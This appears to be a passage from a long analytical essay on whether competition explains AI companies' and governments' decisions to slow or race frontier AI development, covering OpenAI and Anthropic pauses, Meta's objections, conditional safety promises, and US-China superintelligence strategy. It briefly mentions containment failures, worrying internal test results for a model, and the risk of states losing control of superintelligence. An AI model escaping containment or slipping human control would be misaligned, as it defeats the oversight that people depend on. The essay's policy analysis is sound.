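There is also a structural explanation. Every large developer depends on customers, investors, courts and legislators, who could punish a second public failure, so any large developer might have paused after the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some support to this view. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that a shift of focus towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

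One could separate the two explanations by comparing companies whose incidents received different amounts of attention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face hack as one company's failure, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Fear of outside punishment would be a good explanation if only the company in the headlines stopped work, but companies' own judgement would explain more if they also stopped after incidents that nobody outside knew about. By this standard, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of OpenAI's own judgement than the August pause, because the worrying results came from internal tests. OpenAI may still have been thinking of the blame it would face if the model misbehaved after release.

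OpenAI's leadership could have mattered too. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had written that he hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. A company whose chief scientist wanted to hurry might have repaired its containment systems without stopping work for two weeks. We would know more if OpenAI published who proposed and who opposed each pause.

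### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced a slowdown on November 30. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

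So if Amodei's account is right, an incident can't explain Anthropic's delay as easily as it explains OpenAI's. Competition is a poor explanation too. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly article about the announcement, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals didn't slow down, six weeks would use up nearly half of its lead. The same article notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Two leading competitors were therefore behaving differently, although releasing finished models isn't the same as starting to train a new one, and Google may have delayed training without announcing it.

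Finance may also explain the delay, because Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, eleven days before the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that the company is turning caution into publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. It had also already told investors about the delay in its October 26 prospectus, as a risk that might slow its progress "relative to competitors". It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before the listing.

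The prospectus weakens one version of this story. Anthropic disclosed the delay before its shares began trading, so a wish to impress new shareholders afterwards can explain the announcement but not the delay. A company preparing to sell shares might still have wanted to look responsible, but it might equally have wanted to show rapid growth, which would have been a reason to hurry. Unless those who explain the decision by finance first say which of these effects they expect, their explanation will fit whatever Anthropic does. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, but this doesn't settle the question either, since, as the blogger acknowledges, index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

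Better evidence may come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. Evaluators with access like an employee's could see when the company had planned to start training and whether it keeps to the 14 days. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. If Anthropic did so while its rivals were releasing better models, that would be stronger evidence of its priorities than the first six weeks are.

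An earlier case suggests that Anthropic will sometimes give up some competitive advantage for the sake of caution. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". However, this was his own estimate, made months afterwards.

### Meta and the replies to Amodei

Amodei's September essay called for three steps to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

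Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that each company has its own reasons to be careful, because users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety work without asking anyone else to wait.

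Zuckerberg and Amodei both make structural arguments, based on incentives that face every developer, but Amodei thinks these incentives reward haste and Zuckerberg thinks they reward care. Zuckerberg is more likely to be right about harms that people can see and trace to one company, such as those caused by self-driving cars. Researchers could test his claim by checking whether companies lose customers and pay damages after safety failures.

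Meta might differ from the rest because of its position in the race. An agreement on pace tends to preserve the existing order, which suits leaders better than companies that are catching up. Alberto describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the frontier, and both favoured coordination, which fits this explanation. Freedom Bunker quotes an entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who suspects something similar of Anthropic, arguing that rules aimed only at frontier companies let the established ones write the rules and keep newcomers out.

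Musk's reply is harder to explain this way, since xAI was also behind. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that is behind could support that version of the plan without giving up its chance to catch up.

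The other explanation is Zuckerberg himself. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so his beliefs affect its policy more than a chief executive's usually would, and in August he had published an essay arguing that many people and companies should share the power of advanced AI. In July, more than 1,100 people signed a letter about the lack of tools for slowing AI down, and The AI Daily Brief lists Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among them, along with Amodei and Pachocki. Zuckerberg and Zhao face the same rivals and legal risks but seem to disagree about how much help the industry needs with slowing down, so a prediction about Meta depends on which of them has the final say.

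Events after September can help tell the two explanations apart. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) places Meta among the leaders by mid-October. If Zuckerberg opposed an agreement because Meta was behind, he should become more open to one as Meta stays near the front. If he keeps rejecting it, his convictions become the more likely cause. Recording each company's rank before reading its chief executive's statements would help avoid inferring the rank from the opinion.

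### Promises that depend on others

The policies and the replies contain many conditional promises, in which a company says it will be more careful if its competitors are. These promises are an unusual kind of evidence because the company states both what it believes is holding it back and what it would do if that changed. If a company sincerely promises to slow down when its rivals do, it would not prefer to race ahead while they slowed down, and a rule that bound everyone would change its behaviour.

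Companies can word such promises very differently. Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3.0 contains three of them. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress into one year two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate. The table compares all three with OpenAI's provision. Its last column is an inference from the wording of each policy.

| Condition | What the company says it will do | If nobody can tell whether the condition holds |
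|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own requirements | It keeps them |
| Anthropic: it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It may go ahead |
| Anthropic: strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | It will delay until its own protection is at least as good | It may go ahead |
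| Anthropic: a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay | It has no duty to act |

If OpenAI is uncertain about its rivals, its rule still holds it to its own standard, whereas Anthropic's rule leaves Anthropic free in the same situation. Anthropic expects to be in that situation often, writing that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. Its first two promises also don't require it to delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which may well be the usual case given how close Amodei says the leading companies are. OpenAI's rule is looser in another way, since the company "may" adjust its requirements and decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

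Both companies wrote their rules in the same market, so competition can explain why each mentions its rivals but not who bears the burden when there is doubt. Each company decided that when it drafted its rule. Anthropic kept its version, and the appendix was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when version 3.4 took effect in July.

A developer that makes a conditional promise never has to act on it if the condition isn't met. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and said that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Tech Trenches called the proposal a pledge that Anthropic would never have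 to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse.

One partial check on a company's sincerity is whether it gives up anything to make its own condition more likely to be met. OpenAI has done a little of this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, it complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. It said it would publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this sensitive information could help competitors. Hosting embedded evaluators is a larger sacrifice. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, competition is weakening the arrangement that would let competitors trust each other.

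Competition law is another obstacle that all the American companies share. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, so an agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* mentions antitrust law as a difficulty for any industry-wide slowdown, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. This may be one reason companies publish conditional promises instead of signing contracts with one another.

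Forlini's article makes the stronger claim that coordination is bound to fail if one party doesn't comply, but whether it fails depends on what the others have promised. Suppose each of five companies will slow down once a certain number of the others have, and these numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first company slows down unconditionally, which satisfies the second, then the third, until all five have slowed. If the third company insists on three others instead of two, the process stops after two companies. The market and the other four companies' policies are the same in both cases, so one company's caution about being exploited decides whether two companies slow down or all five do. If every company insisted on all the others, they could keep their promises either by all slowing down or by all racing.

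Competition did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from slowing some of their work for a few weeks. In September, both companies argued that they couldn't slow down alone because less careful rivals would take over the field, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI ia în calcul încetinirea dezvoltării inteligenţei artificiale*. But OpenAI had already done so for two weeks in August, and both companies slowed some of their work that autumn without waiting for an agreement. It is still plausible that competition limits how long a company will hold back alone. These pauses lasted weeks, and a company that was losing customers every month might not keep one going for a year.

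### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Most frontier developers believe that AI could be very dangerous, so they need a reason for building it. Amodei gives the usual one, among others, in his September essay, where he writes that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", or else deprives people of its benefits. Anthropic's worry that the least careful developers would set the pace is a version of the same argument.

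The argument that a company does no harm by building a system starts from the structural claim that somebody will almost certainly build it, because there are many capable developers and the rewards for success are large. Even if this claim is true, the conclusion follows only if three other conditions also hold.

First, the company's system has to take the place of somebody else's. Suppose a careful company's system has an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 10 percent chance. If only one system can succeed in the market, the careful company makes people safer by building, as long as there was more than an 80 percent chance that the rival would otherwise have built its own. But if the rival will build anyway and both systems will be in use, the total risk rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent (1 − 0.92 × 0.90). The phrase "someone else will" could describe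 either case. It sounds most convincing when the rival is certain to go ahead, but then the careful company may be adding a second danger.

The rival's system also has to arrive about as soon as the developer's own would have. Amodei himself argues that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research. If a developer's withdrawal delayed the most capable models by a year, it would provide some of that time, even if somebody else eventually built them.

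Finally, the company must not make its rivals go faster by taking part. Anthropic's two main arguments conflict on this point, because they treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed when justifying building and as changeable when describing its good influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, rivals respond to what Anthropic does, probably including its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi makes the same point more sharply, arguing that Anthropic leads others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety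 practices.

When all three conditions hold, the argument is sound within its limits. They are most likely to hold for a small improvement that many companies could copy within weeks, such as a cheaper version of an existing model. They are much less likely to hold for the first system of a new kind, which perhaps two companies could build.

Even a sound version of the argument supports only the decision to build. It leaves open when to release a system, how long to test it and how much to spend on safeguards, though a company can easily stretch the argument to cover these too. Amodei writes in his second essay that the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices.

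Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The gap might show how much competition limits a single company, since a law would also bind its rivals. It might also reflect caution about a new rule, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly small. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough for self-improving AI to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while the waits Amodei wants from Congress would add 360 to 540. If Anthropic lengthened its own period while Congress did nothing, we would learn that competition had allowed it to wait longer than 14 days.

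Companies could also make it harder for themselves to use the argument carelessly. In version 3.0, Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for its own argument that its systems add little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. When this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve, and Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This is a sensible rule, although Anthropic's own staff draft the analysis that the board and the trust judge, and the outside reviewers the company plans to consult can criticise the reasoning but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

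A simpler test is to ask what a company would do if nobody else were going to build the system. thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals. thezvi suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined it. If so, competition may explain how fast Anthropic works but not why it builds frontier AI at all.

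## What does rivalry explain about the choices of governments on AI?

Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build advanced AI first concerns rivalry between governments, which is the subject of Waltz's theory. Other writers have made similar arguments about *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two papers published a few months apart start from almost the same picture of insecure states that have to protect themselves, but give governments different advice.

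### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to stop each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. Like Waltz, they begin with states that have no authority above them. If one state tries to build superintelligence before its rivals and loses control of the system, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it might use the system to dominate the others, for instance by finding the submarines that carry their nuclear missiles. The project threatens the other states either way, so they will try to disable it.

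Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies could learn about the project, insiders could tamper with the training data and hackers could damage the cooling systems. As a last resort, a rival could fire missiles at the data centre. Moving the data centre underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers. A government that understands this will expect to lose whatever it builds, so it won't try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they claim it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

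Anarchy and the wish to survive explain only why the rivals would worry. Predicting that a government will hold back also requires assuming that it believes superintelligence is possible and would be decisive, that sabotage works, and that both sides are rational. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge", so a secret plan to attack would not deter anyone.

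Their historical examples are weak support for the claim that a great power would attack another's project. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. Their example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might take the risk if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

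Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. So an insecure state may take that risk or hold back, depending largely on how likely it thinks sabotage is, which can't be inferred from the distribution of power.

### Restraint by agreement

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise writers who want the United States to race to superintelligence as it once raced to the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept two of these writers' assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, a state shouldn't race.

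Their main argument against racing is the danger of war, because a rival that understood the importance of superintelligence would want to attack before the project succeeded. A state could escape this danger if its rivals didn't understand that importance, but then they wouldn't be racing and it would have no need to race either. It could try to work in secret, but a project of this size is hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a contest too close to leave time for safety.

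A race also makes a state more likely to lose control of a system that could defeat any army. And whoever ran a successful American project would have as much power over Americans as over foreigners, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. The assumption that states seek to survive doesn't explain why a government would care about this second danger, since a state can survive the loss of its democracy. The danger matters to a government that values democracy, or to officials who fear that the project's managers will replace them, and preserving democracy and staying in office are actor-level goals.

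Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would hold back if the other did but would race if the other raced. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table fits their text only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player.) If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p points on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

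This result depends on the low value of racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, a state would race however much it trusted its rival, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Mearsheimer's great powers, which look for any advantage, might well put the value that high. Hendrycks and colleagues also reason as if it were high when they discuss treaties, because they expect militaries to want the most dangerous capabilities and states to break any agreement not backed by the threat of force. The two papers describe the international system in much the same way, so they disagree about agreements mainly because they differ over what governments want and believe.

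Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how easily the advice to one state can change. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. But if building also carried a 15 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent (1 − 0.85 × 0.90), and the same government should hold back. For humanity as a whole, the original figures already favour restraint if China is as likely as the United States to lose control. The chance of a disaster for everyone would then be 2 percent (0.20 × 0.10) if the United States held back and 10 percent if it built.

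Neither paper recommends an all-out American project, although a congressional commission on relations with China proposed one in 2024. However, governments may not follow such advice, and a government that doesn't share the assumptions behind it can reject it without being irrational.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States has refused to slow down. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) His main domestic measure is a voluntary accord that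 he and six technology companies signed on September 29, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold regular talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first talks were due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two sides would also set up a channel for reporting incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always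 take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this.

The incident channel is useful under either theory, since it makes one side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But these accounts describe no limits on developing AI, and Katzke and Futerman would want such limits. The accounts also don't describe any threat of sabotage, which should be public knowledge if it is already restraining both countries.

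One explanation is that the American government doesn't believe what both papers assume. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, calling the idea that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Washington has also licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it isn't racing consistently. A government that was sure the first superintelligence would settle everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment to build one.

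The sales make more sense if the aim is commercial. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, wanted the world to run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates the military idea of winning from the economic one. Someone preparing for a war fought with AI would guard chips and models closely, while someone who wants economic supremacy sees the contest as more like a race for oil than a race for nuclear weapons. Rivalry could therefore be a reason to ban chip exports or to promote them, depending on what officials think they are competing for.

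China's published plans also fit the commercial picture better. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI policy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Its current Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Published plans are weak evidence, because a government with a secret project would leave it out. Transformer's other evidence is stronger. A national project to build superintelligence should be visible from outside and would require the government to gather the country's computing power in one place, which it hasn't done. This evidence is compatible with military interest in AI. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their enemies.

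### Learning from two cases

The United States and China are the only two states that could plausibly count as similarly placed in AI, and even they aren't equal. American companies have more advanced chips and much more money. Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. This explains the choice by China's position, without assuming that Chinese leaders are more cautious or less ambitious than American ones.

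We couldn't learn much from two states even if they were evenly matched. Suppose each government chooses between strict and loose rules. If each chose at random, they would agree half the time, while if their position dictated the choice, they would always agree. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the governments agree, raise the probability of the structural one only to 67 percent. Ten governments choosing at random would all agree once in 512 times, so agreement among ten would be much stronger evidence. If the two governments disagree, it is hard to say why, because they differ in many ways besides their position.

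We can learn more by comparing one government at different times. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, though the balance between the United States and China was practically the same as the day before. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that day, and Sacks cited it as proof that the order had to be revoked, but the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal it. Both administrations said they wanted to stay ahead of China, but Biden's restricted chip exports to slow China down, while Trump's loosened the restrictions. An analyst would have needed to know who won the election to predict these changes in policy.

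The same disagreement exists in American politics now. In November 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development, though she faces the same competition from China as Trump does.

Britain and the European Union may seem to be another similar pair. Both are partners of the United States, and neither has an independent company that leads the field. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain and the EU have less to lose than the United States from strict rules on frontier developers, which may be one reason their leaders talk about such rules more readily.

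They have nevertheless taken different routes. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The EU has also postponed some of the Act's other duties. The National Law Review reported in July that requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, would now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

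Britain has no frontier AI law, although its prime minister sounds more alarmed than almost any other leader. On November 30, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Britain will chair the G20 next year, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the AI Security Institute still relies on companies to let it test their models, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of powers to inspect models and to stop dangerous work. The committee wants a bill in the next session.

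Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In the meantime, it has tried a narrower measure, a new clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

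Rivalry between Washington and Beijing affects both Britain and the EU, so it can't explain this difference. The size of their markets might. A company that left the EU would give up about 450 million potential customers, compared with fewer than 70 million in Britain, so the EU can demand more before companies leave. But market size doesn't explain why the EU then postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a pause in 2025.

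### The companies that sell the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, attributes American policy largely to company influence. It argues that technology companies have promoted the story of a race with China and used it to get the policies they wanted. The Transformer article, written by one of the co-authors, sets out the evidence.

American technology companies and investors have cited competition with China for years. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI policy,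 and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The influence of companies could also explain why chip policy reversed when the presidency changed hands. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, shared the outlook of Biden's officials. Several of Trump's officials came from or invested in companies that stood to gain from looser rules, and Nvidia lobbied for the right to sell abroad. Phenomenal World (2025) similarly argues that American technology companies had made as much profit as they could under the controls and began to look overseas. Company influence fits the timing of the reversal much better than the balance of power does.

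It also has the weakness that critics found in neoclassical realism. Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite things, so whichever policy a government adopted, one could point to a company that had asked for it. Trump may also have appointed people from the industry because they already agreed with him. Researchers could test the explanation better by checking how often governments adopted policies that nearly every large company opposed. Commercial motives also aren't the only ones involved. The article names Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, among the influences on Biden's policy, and discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

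Rivalry and lobbying may work together. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, rivalry would explain why the race argument persuades officials, who already worry about China. Companies' lobbying would then determine whether the argument is used to support export controls, military contracts or weaker safety rules.

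### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the story of an AI race carried risks separate from those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work calls the story a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues agree. They think that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, but that China may feel compelled to join if the idea takes hold.

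Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how this could happen. With the payoffs they assign, it would take a lot of alarming talk to make a state give up restraint. But if racing alone were nearly as attractive as mutual restraint, a few speeches about dominance might be enough to make a nervous government start racing. The other side would then have good reason to race too, even though neither country's power or weapons had changed.

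There is a little evidence that race talk affects Chinese debates. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, though that person was in a position to know.

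On the other hand, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, and the Transformer article itself argues that China still isn't racing towards AGI. On that evidence, the prophecy hasn't fulfilled itself in nine years. But China may have held back only because it lacked the chips, in which case it could start racing when the shortage ends.

The effect of talk is also difficult to separate from that of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls lead China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. Phenomenal World judges that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. A Chinese official deciding whether the United States is racing would presumably learn more from a ban on chips than from a newspaper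 advertisement. Softer language might then do little good while the controls remain, and dropping them would have its own disadvantages if superintelligence is decisive.

### Is it an arms race?

Scholars also disagree about whether to call AI competition an "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many of the same scholars accept that there could be an arms race in military AI, and some prefer "technology race" for the rest of the competition.

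Some critics go further. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls the AI race "the race that isn't one". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that the label is valuable to American companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. That is a reason to distrust people who profit from the term, but it doesn't show that the term is wrong.

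Describing AI competition as an arms race suggests different policies from comparing AI to electricity, as Chinese planners have. In an arms race, a rival's gain is normally one's own loss. If AI is more like electricity, both countries can gain from better medicine or cheaper software, and a lead of a few months matters less. Katzke and Futerman accept both descriptions for different parts of the field. They consider arms control unlikely to work for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and AI will be everywhere in the economy. They think it could work for superintelligence, since building it would need the very largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. They admit that this could change if developers learned to train such systems on smaller or scattered computers.

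Other comparisons may fit better than the nuclear one. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for a patent. In that model, investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. Barnhart compares AI to the space race, where prestige mattered a great deal. A government that wanted prestige might race even if it expected no military advantage.

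Researchers could test the label for military AI by checking whether each side's spending responds to the other's. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, and during that period Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China spent three times as much on AI as the United States. Reliable Chinese figures for the same years would help show whether the two governments were raising their budgets in response to each other or because the technology had improved.
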